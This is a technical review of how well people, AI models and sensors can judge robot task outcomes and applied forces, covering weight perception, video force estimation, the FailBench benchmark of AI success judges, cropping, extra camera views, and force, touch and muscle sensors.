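Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005), in *Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting*, compared the cues available in movement with the cues that viewers use. They first recorded ten people who lifted small boxes of 50 to 850 g without knowing the weight in advance. The best predictor of weight was the duration of the grasp, from when the hand stopped at the box until the lift began, which explained 34% of the variance. The duration of the lift explained 19%, and the time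 taken to put the box down explained 8%. Together, the three explained 45%.

The researchers then took high-speed videos of a hand lifting a box and stretched or shortened each phase separately. Viewers relied mainly on the lift. When the researchers varied the durations of the lift and the putting-down phase together, the lift explained 28% of the variance in viewers' estimates and the putting-down phase less than 1%. In another experiment, they varied the grasp and the first eighth of a second of the lift by equal proportions. The early lift explained 15% of the variance and the grasp 2%.

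So viewers largely ignored the cue that tracked weight best, even though it was in the video. In the lens model, this is poor matching, which counts as judge error. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that viewers may have missed the cue because the grasp is too short to time by eye (it lasted less than a fifth of a second), because almost nothing moves during it, or because they have already begun looking toward where the box will go. The video could have contained more information about weight than the 45% indicates, because three durations don't capture everything in it.

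Experience with the action may reduce judges' errors. In *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, Albergoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023) showed 56 people the same videos of a powerlifter deadlifting 80%, 90% and 100% of his maximum (167.5, 190 and 210 kg). They blurred his face and covered the weight plates. After each clip, viewers answered a yes-or-no question about whether he had lifted a particular percentage of his maximum, so guessing would score 50%.

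| Weight lifted | Powerlifters, median correct | People without lifting experience, median correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of maximum | 87.5% | 75% |
| 90% of maximum | 58.3% | 41.7% |

At the maximum weight (100%), where the lifter visibly trembled, the groups didn't differ reliably. At 90%, the inexperienced viewers scored below chance because they often failed to recognize that weight when the question named it, though they almost never mistook it for the maximum.

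The groups watched the same recordings, so the difference between the groups must come from the viewers. The clips lasted 5.0, 5.6 and 6.7 seconds for the three weights, so a viewer with a stopwatch who knew that heavier lifts take longer could have told the weights apart. Channel loss was therefore close to zero, and nearly all the errors, including those of the powerlifters, were judge error.

The evidence that lifting experience caused the advantage is weaker. The inexperienced viewers also reported no experience watching deadlifts, and among powerlifters accuracy didn't rise with years of practice. People who did CrossFit, a training program that includes deadlifts, didn't differ reliably from either group.

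### Why a robot's movements may reveal less

Human bodies give way under a load, which changes how they move, but many robot arms are designed to resist this. A position-controlled arm repeatedly compares its joints' actual positions with their target positions, and its motors apply the torque needed to correct the difference. With a heavier object, the motors draw more current, but the hand may follow almost the same path at the same speed.

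How much a load shows depends on stiffness. To a first approximation, a force F displaces a springy structure of stiffness k by

displacement = F / k

Suppose an arm has an effective stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter. One extra kilogram, which weighs 9.8 newtons (N), would lower the hand by about 1 mm. If one pixel of the video covers 2 mm, the hand would move only half a pixel, and a controller that keeps correcting until no error remains would eliminate even that movement. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the same kilogram would lower the hand by about 2 cm, which is easily visible. A stiff arm may also slow down or shake as it nears the limit of its motors, but below that limit a viewer may see no sign of the extra weight.

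Repetition can make human lifts similar in the same way. Earlier studies reported that people who repeatedly lift a known weight settle into a standard movement whatever the weight, so Hamilton and colleagues presented their boxes in random order. *Does that look heavy to you?*, which compared younger and older adults, also suggests that similar movements are harder to judge. The older adults' estimates were especially poor for light boxes that differed by about 300 g, which people lifted at similar speeds.

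Designers can add the missing cues to a robot's movements. In *Understanding Object Weight from Human and Humanoid Lifting Actions*, Sciutti, Patane and colleagues (2014) studied which properties of human lifts people use to judge weight, then used them to build simple lifting behaviors for a humanoid robot. Without training, people recognized weights from the robot's lifts about as well as from human lifts. But the designers had supplied the connection between weight and movement, so a robot that chose its lift based on the wrong weight would mislead viewers much as an actor with a false expectation would.

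### Force estimates by machines

Software can measure changes too small or too brief for a person to notice, but this doesn't guarantee that it can judge an object's weight. In *Careful with That!*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues wanted a robot to infer from human movements how heavy an object was and how much care it required. They found their approach inadequate for telling light objects from heavy ones.

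Force estimates from video are better when something in view bends. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, used a soft 3D-printed gripper with ribbed fingers that bend visibly as they press on an object. A camera on the robot's wrist films the fingers, and software keeps only their edges. A neural network trained on 47.5 minutes of pressing against a force sensor then estimates the force from the fingers' shape. Its average error was 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate from the gripper's motor current, which often indicated substantial force when there was almost none.

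The test covered only three recordings, but the estimates were useful in practice. Chen and colleagues used them to label demonstrations, from which a policy learned to propose actions together with their expected forces. The robot inserted a plug in 11 of 15 trials when it chose the proposal closest to a target force, compared with 4 of 15 when it chose one at random. The method could estimate only the force pressing directly against the fingers, not sideways forces or torques. A rigid gripper would give the network little or no visible evidence of force.

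Two other systems estimate force without a soft gripper in view. Both use Hoi!, a dataset of people opening and closing doors, drawers and similar objects, sometimes with a handheld gripper that measures force. *VidForce* (Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts force from fixed-camera video. On the 48 test recordings with measured force, its estimate of the peak was off by 4.81 N on average, roughly the weight of half a liter of water. GPT-5.5, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, was off by 6.85 N when given eight frames. The torque errors were 0.301 newton-meters for *VidForce* and 0.693 for GPT-5.5.

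A model can also learn how much force such objects usually take, so these figures don't show how much force is visible in a particular video. A lookup that was given the correct object type and action, and returned the average force for that combination, had an error of 6.09 N, only 1.28 N more than VidForce overall. The video made more difference for the nine interactions above 20 N, where the error was 7.26 N for VidForce and 12.53 N for the lookup. Movement also contributed, since removing detailed motion information in a separate comparison raised the error from 5.38 N to 6.98 N.

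*EgoPhys* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates peak force from head-mounted camera video, with an average error of 5.205 N on 36 test clips. It also estimates mechanical work, the energy that goes into moving the object, with an error of 0.894 joules. The model combines three kinds of evidence, which Dong and colleagues also tested separately. The general appearance of the scene and object gave the lowest error, at 5.75 N, compared with 6.40 N for brief events around the contact and 7.04 N for motion. They split the clips at random, so clips from one recording could appear in both training and testing. The model may therefore have matched some drawers and doors to resistances it had learned in training.

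Such general knowledge is least reliable when a judge most needs to know the force. The average force for opening a drawer or turning a hinge is misleading if the drawer is jammed or the hinge has rusted. Mohiuddin and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to underestimate force in the heaviest interactions, and that they need broader data to distinguish objects that look alike but resist differently. They leave inserting a USB plug to future work.

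Errors of about 5 N are also too large for delicate tasks. When Chen and colleagues' robot was about to grasp an empty soda can, the predicted forces of its 32 candidate actions ranged only from 4.45 to 6.36 N, a spread of less than half VidForce's average error.

### Forces that leave a visible trace and forces that may not

A force is visible in a video when it bends something, moves something, or slows a movement enough for the camera to capture the change. The same force may be easy to see in one episode and invisible in another.

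| Quantity | Possible visible trace | When the trace can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a lifted object | The lifter leans, or the lift starts slowly | A stiff arm follows the same path with any load |
| Resistance of a drawer or door | The pull starts slowly, or the object jerks loose | A strong motor opens it at a fixed speed |
| Grip force | A soft finger bends, or a soft object dents | Rigid fingers hold a rigid object |
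| Force during an insertion | The part slows, tilts or flexes | The arm, the part and the fixture are all stiff |
| Seating torque of a screw | The turning slows and stops | A tool turns at a fixed speed and shuts off by itself |

Grip force on a rigid object is a clear case of channel loss. Two fingers can hold an object of weight W by friction only if each presses with a force N of at least

N = W / (2μ)

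where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. With μ = 0.5, a metal block of 1 kg requires 9.8 N from each finger. A viewer who sees the block hang steadily can infer that the grip is at least this strong, but 12 N and 60 N would look the same. If the object is an egg, the intact shell also sets an upper limit. The metal block sets no such limit at ordinary grip forces, and neither a more experienced viewer nor a better model could find one in the picture.

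Seating torque, the torque that tightens a screw after its head meets the surface, is also hard to judge from video. In a stiff joint, the torque can rise severalfold while the screw turns through only a small angle. Even a precise measurement of that angle wouldn't determine the torque, because thread friction varies from one screw to the next. After the tool is removed, a screw tightened to half the required torque can look exactly like one tightened fully.

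## Which robot outcomes are misjudged on video, and do closer or additional views help?

Some failures are hard to see on video. A half-tightened screw, for example, can look finished, unlike a cup that missed the shelf. This may explain why AI judges did worst in *FailBench* on tasks whose outcome depends on contact. *FailBench* asked 13 AI models whether 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The attempts came from 14 public datasets, 12 of real robots and two simulated. The best model reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. None of the 13 models scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly.

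### Where the labels came from

The collection has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally while a trained policy or a human operator attempted the task. In most of the others, someone staged the mistake or created it afterward, for example by pairing a successful recording with a different instruction. The researchers wanted mostly natural failures because a judge can learn to spot traces of such editing without understanding the outcome.

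The success and failure labels came from the original datasets. In the two simulated datasets, a program determined the outcome by checking the simulator's state. For many of the real robots, an operator or evaluator who ran the attempt recorded the outcome. That person may know things the camera missed, so these labels can reveal errors in judging the video that a label based on the video alone would share.

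The researchers inspected about a quarter of the episodes and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label. They also left out intermediate grades, such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", from several datasets. These choices make the labels more trustworthy but remove borderline cases, so the same judges would probably do worse on unselected attempts.

Balanced accuracy matters here because many robot-failure datasets have uneven numbers of successes and failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to analyze robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the episodes were failures. On FailBench's sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same dataset, it correctly identified every failure but mislabeled 28 of the successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

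### Visible motion and contact

Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it, also from Google, with 0.75. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and none beat the general-purpose model it was built from. One of them, Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), beat its parent model on the two datasets from its own developers, but on the other eleven datasets with both outcomes it averaged 0.596 and the parent 0.639. Training on one laboratory's failures may do little to help a model detect failures in another laboratory's recordings.

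Scores varied widely between datasets, as this selection shows.

| Dataset and tasks | Views given to the judge | Best of 13 judges | Average of 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, six tasks with staged failures | 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL, moving items between bins | 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail, picking, placing and pushing | 3 (still images) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench, stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
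| RH20T, 15 kinds of skill | 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE, assembly and disassembly | 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

In REASSEMBLE, a person remotely controls a robot arm that fits parts onto a standard task board and removes them. The judges saw 124 short segments in which the robot aligned, twisted, pushed or released a part. With so few segments, the best score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so even the best judge was barely distinguishable from a guesser. Higher scores are possible, since Gemma scored 0.61 to 0.65 on the same segments in later runs, most of which hid the irrelevant parts of the picture.

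FailBench concludes that judges do well when an object's motion shows the outcome and poorly when the outcome depends on contact. The scores fit this explanation, but the evidence for it is an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, without a fixed protocol. FailBench also doesn't classify the episodes by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. In the errors that were read, the judges usually noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, but missed grippers that closed on nothing and grasps that slipped. REASSEMBLE also involves small parts and an unfamiliar board, which might make it hard to judge even where the contact is visible.

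### The answer "success" when the evidence is unclear

Gemma writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers found that it often identified what was uncertain and then answered "success" anyway. For one failed stacking attempt, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, it answered without settling whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the drawer's mouth. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

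Some of these errors occurred even though the video contained the necessary evidence. In one episode, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning nevertheless described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

One dataset of 30 episodes contains only failures. Gemini recognized 12 of them, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) 16, and Gemma 22. Gemini recognized 17 in a later run, so these counts are unstable. The lean toward success isn't universal, because the specialist models RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B labeled almost everything a failure. Leaning toward success may also be reasonable in some settings. FailBench drew its sample from a set of RH20T episodes in which successes outnumber failures by about 14 to 1, so "success" is a sensible default there. But on an even mix of successes and failures, the same lean means the cutoff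 for labeling an episode a success is too low.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters before wrong answers and 1,464 before right ones, so the errors don't come from reasoning too little about the hard cases. But a confusing episode may cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so we can't tell from this comparison whether more reasoning about the same episode would help. Testing that would require varying the reasoning effort on the same episodes.

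### Newer models on related episodes

None of the 13 judges is among today's strongest models. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested three newer models on episodes from two of the datasets that FailBench draws on.

| Judge | ArmnetBench | Robometer, unfamiliar robots and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 13 in *FailBench* | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

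All figures are balanced accuracies, but we can't use the table to measure progress between models because the episodes differ. For example, FailBench used one policy's attempts at 12 ArmnetBench tasks, some with two arms, while Chen used seven policies' attempts at eight. Still, the newer models judged one set of ArmnetBench episodes with over 90% accuracy from just four still frames and one camera. For that set, missing information can account for at most about seven points of lost accuracy. Chen's test didn't include REASSEMBLE, so we can't tell from it whether newer models can judge contact-rich assembly.

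Chen also had one person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, one from each of 200 datasets. In 65 of them, the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The three newer models were right on 93% to 94% of the other 135, but that figure excludes the 65 unclear videos. Chen notes that a verdict may be impossible when the object is out of view or the video ends too soon.

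Frames from more moments can also help. Chen's own judge, RoboJev, scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time when it received ten frames from each Robometer episode, but 78% with the final frame alone. A final frame may show a cup in the right place without showing that the robot spilled its contents on the way. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a similar change, from still snapshots to raw video, to catch failures partway through an attempt.

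### Cropping the picture

FailBench tried to help the judges by cropping videos to the region needed to judge the outcome. A model called the localizer received four frames and the task instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a box around this region. The judge then received the cropped video with the same prompt and settings as before. FailBench left videos from wrist cameras and other moving cameras uncropped.

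With Gemini as both localizer and judge, mean balanced accuracy rose about 2.3 points with cropping, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If crops made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5 times in a thousand. The largest gain was 10.7 points, on a simulated dataset with a wide view of the workspace. On PhAIL, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. On REASSEMBLE, it rose from 0.567 to 0.591, but with 12 verdicts corrected and nine made wrong, that gain could easily be chance.

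A crop adds no information to the recording, so the gain must come from the judge making fewer errors. Results from a different judge support this. On the simulated dataset where Gemini gained 10.7 points, Gemma scored 0.727 with or without the same boxes.

Part of the problem may be the model's own loss of resolution. Many vision models shrink an image or divide it into a limited number of patches before analyzing it. A peg that covers a few dozen pixels of a wide shot may then be too coarse to judge, even though the original file shows it adequately. This counts as judge error because the detail reached the model and the model discarded it. (If the experimenters had shrunk the video before sending it, the same loss would be channel loss.)

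Clutter seems to matter as well. In a test with Gemma as the judge, the researchers compared four versions of the same videos:

| Version of the video | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full picture | 0.768 |
| Full picture, with everything outside the box blacked out | 0.784 |
| Cropped to the box | 0.787 |
| Cropped, then enlarged to the original size | 0.774 |

Blacking out the surroundings helped almost as much as cropping, even though it left the important region at its original size. At least for Gemma, much of the benefit of cropping apparently came from removing distractions.

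### Why the remaining error can't be divided

The cropping experiment shows that some of the error was judge error, but it doesn't show how much of the rest was. Nobody has calculated an ideal observer's error rate for these videos, so the only upper bound on channel loss is the error rate of the best available judge. On the RoboFAC episodes, Gemma was wrong about 5% of the time and GPT-4o about 15%. Channel loss can therefore account for at most five of GPT-4o's 15 points, and judge error for at least ten, give or take the sampling error of a 60-episode test. On REASSEMBLE, even Gemma's best run had an error rate of 35%, so channel loss there could be anywhere from zero to 35 points.

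Agreement among the judges doesn't show whether the videos contain enough information to judge the outcome either. Eleven judges remain after excluding the two that nearly always answered "failure", and all eleven were wrong on only 59 episodes. Some of the other videos may still lack the necessary information, because when eleven judges guess, at least one will usually be right by luck. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78 overall but only 0.55 on contact-rich assembly.

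Some of the apparent error may come from the labels. In BotFails, a dataset of kitchen tasks, the original researchers marked anomalies frame by frame, and FailBench counts an episode as a failure if any frame is marked. If the robot fumbled, recovered and finished the task, a judge who answered "success" because the task was completed would be marked wrong.

Four of the datasets also include force or sound recordings, but FailBench gave the judges only images and instructions. Its results therefore can't show how many verdicts those recordings would have corrected.

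### What a second camera can and cannot resolve

A crop only rearranges existing evidence, whereas a second camera can supply new evidence. The main reason is depth. In a simple model of a camera, a point at distance Z in front of the lens and X to the side of its axis appears at image position

u = f · X / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged, so every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. This is why OpenAI's evaluators could mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it.

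A second camera a distance B to the side, pointing the same way, sees the point at a slightly different position. The shift d between the two images gives the distance:

Z = f · B / d

An error of one pixel in d changes the estimated distance by about Z² / (f · B). Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the object is 1 m away, so that one pixel covers 1 mm sideways. A one-pixel error then shifts the depth estimate by 1 cm if the cameras are 10 cm apart, and by 2 mm if they are 50 cm apart. A camera at a right angle to the first measures depth even more precisely, because it sees the first camera's depth as sideways distance. It would show a five-centimeter gap between hand and object as 50 pixels wide. OpenAI's white lines supplied depth cues without a second camera.

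Some AI systems that control robots already calculate a point's position in space from two views. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model without depth sensors does this by finding matching pixels in the two views.

A second camera also helps when something blocks the view from only one side. If the gripper hides a cup's handle from the front, a camera behind the robot may show it. A second camera close to the first adds little, because the gripper will probably block both.

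However, no outside camera can see surfaces that the parts enclose, such as the metal contacts inside a socket once the plug fills it. A viewer can sometimes infer the plug's depth from how much of it still sticks out, and a closer camera helps with this. With the camera described above, a half-millimeter gap covers half a pixel at 1 m but two and a half pixels at 20 cm. Enlarging the distant picture could not recover that detail. But if a latch inside the socket can fail to engage while the plug sits at the same depth, every outside view will look the same whether or not it engages. Outside views also look the same whether a rigid gripper squeezes a rigid block lightly or firmly.

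### Judging the same episodes with more views

In FailBench, judges did not score higher on datasets with more camera views. The best judge scored 0.95 on RoboFAC with one view and 0.60 on REASSEMBLE with three. The tasks also differed, so these scores don't show whether extra views help. A fair test would give the same judge the same episodes with different numbers of views.

Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, showed several AI judges robot episodes first from an outside camera alone, then from both that camera and one on the gripper.

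| Judge | Simulated episodes, one view → two | Real episodes, one view → two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% → 63% | 55% → 58% |
| PaliGemma2 (3B) | 47% → 53% | 54% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 68% → 69% | 69% → 75% |
| I-FailSense | 91% → 88% | 71% → 74% |

The second view raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons and lowered it in two. An ideal observer would never do worse with an additional view, so any real drop is the judge's error. With 276 real episodes, though, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Grislain and colleagues created the failures by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instruction, such as turning a block left when the robot had turned it right. One outside view often shows this mismatch clearly enough, so the test provides little evidence about hidden contact.

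Pacaud and colleagues found a larger benefit, which depended on how the judge received the images. They trained versions of Guardian to judge, from pictures taken before and after a step, whether a robot had completed it.

| Views | All images combined into one picture | Images supplied separately |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Several | 0.74 | 0.83 |

With separate images, additional views raised accuracy by 11 points. Supplying the same views separately instead of in one grid raised it by nine points, which Pacaud and colleagues attribute to visual clutter in the grid. These are averages over several datasets, some of which have only one camera, so the gain may differ where more views were available. Grislain and colleagues had combined all their images into one picture, which may be one reason their second view helped so little.

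Which view the judge gets can matter as much as how many. One view can mislead a judge even when others contradict it, as in an example from *FailBench*. A robot was supposed to put some grapes in a box, but its jaws never closed. One camera made the grapes appear to be in the gripper, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success", reasoning that the grapes were inside the jaws. Unlike OpenAI's evaluators, Gemma had the evidence to recognize that the first view was misleading, but it didn't reconcile the views.

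*ROVER* (2025) compared how well its AI judges estimated a robot's progress through a task from different single views. They did best with the camera on the robot's wrist and worse with fixed cameras to the left or right, probably because the arm or an object sometimes blocked the view. If a test starts from a badly placed camera, almost any second view will look valuable. *Seeing Across Views* (2025), which tests models on spatial questions about robot scenes, guards against this by using the most informative outside view as its single-view baseline.

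Simple ways of combining views can work. *Grounded World Model* (2026) uses an AI model to score pictures of actions a robot might take. In simulation, averaging the scores from two cameras corrected the weaker camera's error and kept all the correct choices from the stronger one. This was a small test on planned actions, not on recordings of finished attempts. A plain average could also fail on the grapes if the misleading view produced a very confident score.

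Published scores for single-view and multi-view judging are not always comparable. Google DeepMind (2026) reports both for its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model, but notes that the two tests contain different examples. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much additional cameras help.

### Acting with fewer cameras

Robots can sometimes act well with few cameras, but this is weak evidence that few views are enough to judge outcomes. Bagherieh and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 control a simulated robot on 120 tasks. It succeeded in 82.8% of episodes with all cameras, 80.8% with only the fixed cameras and 80.0% with only the wrist camera. These differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the all-camera figure is 80.6% to 84.9%.

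The robot could make up for a missing view by moving. With only the wrist camera, it first pulled its arm back to see more of the scene. It could also look again after each action and retry if something had gone wrong. A judge watching a recording can use only the angles that were recorded.

Some policies perform much worse with fewer cameras. *PEAfowl* (2026) presents a policy for a two-armed robot, trained on demonstrations. The policy succeeded 47.1% of the time with all its cameras, 35.0% without the front camera, and 26.8% with only the head camera. Even considering only how well the robot acts, a camera's value depends on the policy and the task.

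A robot also gets information from contact while it acts. In one of Bagherieh and colleagues' episodes, the robot tried to put an object on a shelf, and something outside every camera's view blocked its arm. The model compared the position where the arm had stopped with the one it had commanded, inferred that there was another shelf above, and changed its approach. Someone watching the video would see the arm stop but, without the robot's commands and joint readings, might not know that it had hit anything.

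## What do force, touch and sound sensors add?

Sensors that respond to contact can detect what outside cameras miss, such as a hidden latch engaging or how hard a gripper squeezes a rigid block, but the right sensor depends on what is being measured. A gripper's two fingers push on a block with equal and opposite forces, which cancel before they reach the wrist. A force sensor in the wrist therefore gives the same reading for a 12 N grip as for a 60 N grip, while pressure pads on the fingertips would give clearly different readings.

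### What each sensor measures

A wrist force–torque sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and measures the push along three axes and the twist about each. Tactile skin covers the fingertips. In one common design, a tiny camera films a soft gel pad from the inside as it deforms, and software calculates how hard the object presses into the pad (normal force) and drags along it (shear) at many points. Motor current, which rises with the load, is cheaper to record. Muscle sensors measure the voltages on a person's skin when the muscles underneath contract.

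| Sensor | Verdict it can help settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist force–torque sensor | Whether a connector resisted and then gave way | Grip force, which cancels between the fingers |
| Tactile skin | Whether the object slipped, and how much of the finger touched it | Details of contacts farther along the part |
| Motor current | Whether a gripper closed on something, or a power screwdriver met resistance | Small forces, which gear friction hides |
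| Muscle sensors | How hard a human demonstrator pinched, and with which finger | Where on the object the force acted |
| Microphone | Whether and when a latch clicked | Silent contacts, and which part made the sound |

Even an accurate reading settles only a criterion stated in the quantity it measures. Engineers estimate how firmly a tightened screw clamps two parts together with

clamping force = T / (K · d)

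where T is the tightening torque, d is the screw's diameter and K is a number that depends mostly on friction. For a 6 mm screw tightened to 9 newton-meters, the clamping force is 10,000 N if K is 0.15 but only 6,000 N if K is 0.25. A torque sensor can establish that the screw reached 9 newton-meters. It can't establish that the joint holds with 8,000 N unless someone also knows the friction.

### An insertion, step by step

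Suppose a robot pushes a plug down into a socket with a latch and stops when the force reaches 40 N (the numbers here are invented). Before contact, the wrist sensor measures only the weight of the gripper and plug, which software subtracts, so the force trace stays near zero. When the plug touches the rim, the force rises to about 3 N. If the plug is off-center, the sensor also measures a sideways force and a twist. The plug then slides in against 5 to 8 N of friction.

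In the last millimeter, the plug has to bend the latch aside, and the force climbs to 25 N. The latch then snaps in with a click, and the force falls to 8 N within a few thousandths of a second. When the plug hits the bottom of the socket, it stops moving and the force rises to 40 N. The video shows only the plug going down and stopping. The table compares this with three failures.

| Outcome | Force along the push | Depth the gripper reaches | Fingertip pads | Side camera |
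|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug latches | Peak, sudden drop, then a steep rise | Full | Steady grip | Plug looks flush |
| Plug jams partway | Rise to 40 N with no drop | 3 mm short | Steady grip | Small gap, if the gripper doesn't hide it |
| Plug bottoms out but the latch doesn't engage | Steep rise with no earlier drop | Full | Steady grip | Plug looks flush |
| Plug jams, then slips in the fingers | Peak, drop, then another rise | Full | Plug slides along the pads | Gripper may hide the plug |

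The final force can't distinguish the four attempts, because all of them can end at 40 N. A force peak followed by a drop is better evidence, but a slip can also produce one. A judge needs readings from the fingertip pads or a clear view of the plug to rule out a slip. A click at the moment of the drop would also help, although a plug can click when it knocks against the housing.

For similar reasons, automatic detectors often use a stretch of the trace instead of a single reading. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoTacWAM*, built one for plug insertion and whiteboard wiping. It combines recent forces and torques at the fingertips with the robot's movements, and signals a failure only when the evidence persists. The robot succeeded more often at both tasks when it could retry after these signals. The detector was therefore useful, but we can't infer from this improvement how often it was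 wrong.

The useful part of the signal also depends on the task. In *FTACT* (2025), a robot presses a bottle against a table and sets it upright. Contact with the table caused sudden changes in the force along one axis and the torque about the other two, so a judge who looked only at the total force might have missed part of the evidence.

### Judges with and without force data

The most direct way to measure what a sensor adds to a verdict is a channel ablation, in which judges get the same episodes with and without the sensor's readings. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) ran one on episodes in which simulated robots dropped an object while lifting it. The judges knew that the attempt had failed and had to name the cause. The researchers had caused each drop by weakening the grip, making the object heavier or making its surface more slippery, so they knew the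 right answer.

They first trained classifiers to measure how much information about the cause each channel contained. A classifier using wrist forces, torques and gripper readings identified the right cause 98.6% of the time. The best of several image classifiers was right 54.5% of the time, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common cause. Channel loss was therefore at most 1.4 points with the force data, but could be anything up to 45.5 points with the images.

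Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of this contrast follows from their design. The simulator doesn't show grip force, weight or friction in its images, which also lack cues that a real camera might record, such as an arm sagging under a load. They didn't test human observers. When the robot had failed because it couldn't find its target, images alone gave 91.0% accuracy.

Next, they gave six fairly small AI models 35 of the dropped-object episodes. The force data came as ten lines of text, with figures such as peak force, average force and when slipping began.

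| Model | Images | Force data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31% | 54% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 31% | 51% | 46% |
| Pixtral-12B | 34% | 49% | 46% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 31% | 29% | 29% |

Always naming the most common cause would score 40% on these episodes. Four models beat that with force data alone, and each got five to eight more episodes right than it had from images. But the test is small, and Llama's lead over the fixed guess, 19 right answers (54%) to 14, could be due to chance.

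All six models fell far short of the classifier's 98.6%. Some of the shortfall may be channel loss, because a ten-line text summary can't hold a whole force trace. But as with extra camera views, any real drop from adding images, such as Llama's, is the judge's error. The force data also didn't make the models good at recognizing their own mistakes. Pixtral, for instance, tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong.

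This experiment concerns the causes of known failures, not whether an attempt succeeded. To test judgments of success, *FailBench* suggests giving judges the force and sound recordings that its own test left out.

Jin and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether the fingertips were touching the held object. Touch scored 99.9%, and a camera on the wrist scored 92.2%. The comparison is biased toward touch because they generated the correct answers by applying thresholds to the touch pads' own signals. The camera still did well on contact that was close and mostly in view.

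### Muscle signals from a human demonstrator

When a person demonstrates a task, fingertip sensors can get in the way or hide the hand from the camera. *ForceBand* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a wristband with eight pairs of electrodes and a motion sensor. A neural network estimates the force at each fingertip from these signals. It was trained on ten hours of recordings in which people also wore thin force sensors on their fingers.

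The wristband's force estimates had less than half the error of estimates from video. It also detected contact better, especially for fingers that the camera often couldn't see. He et al. scored detection from 0 to 1, with missed contacts and false alarms both lowering the score. For the ring finger, the wristband scored 0.76 and the video model 0.40. For the little finger, which was in contact only 7% of the time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.31.

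A better video model might close some of the gap, but it would get little information about a finger that is completely hidden. The wristband's estimates are less accurate than direct measurements, and it was tested on only four users, each of whom needed about 15 minutes of calibration with fingertip sensors.

He and colleagues used the estimated forces to train a robot to pick up, squeeze and put down objects. Force information made a large difference only when the success criterion involved force. The robot squeezed properly in 72 of 80 trials, whereas a policy that could only open or close the gripper never did. For picking and placing alone, the open-or-close policy did slightly better, succeeding in 84 of 90 trials compared with 80 for the force-trained policy.

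### How much force and touch help a robot act

Many experiments measure how these sensors affect a policy's performance. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for three simulated assembly tasks: pushing an 8 mm peg into a hole with about 0.1 mm of clearance on each side, meshing a gear, and threading a nut. The researchers gave the robot a slightly wrong position for the target, then retrained the policy without cameras, without force sensing, or without either. The table shows success rates at the largest position error, typically several millimeters.

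| Task | Cameras and force | Cameras only | Force only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 96.6% | 78.1% | 30.7% | 19.1% |
| Gear | 98.2% | 98.2% | 63.7% | 34.8% |
| Nut | 96.5% | 91.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

Across all the position errors tested, removing force from the policy with cameras lowered performance by 0 to 1 point on the gear, 5 to 8 on the nut and 12 to 18 on the peg. The figure for the peg is rough, because results without force varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs. Removing the cameras lowered performance far more, by 34 to 66 points at the largest error. A camera can show where the hole is before the peg arrives, but a force sensor gives information about the hole only after contact.

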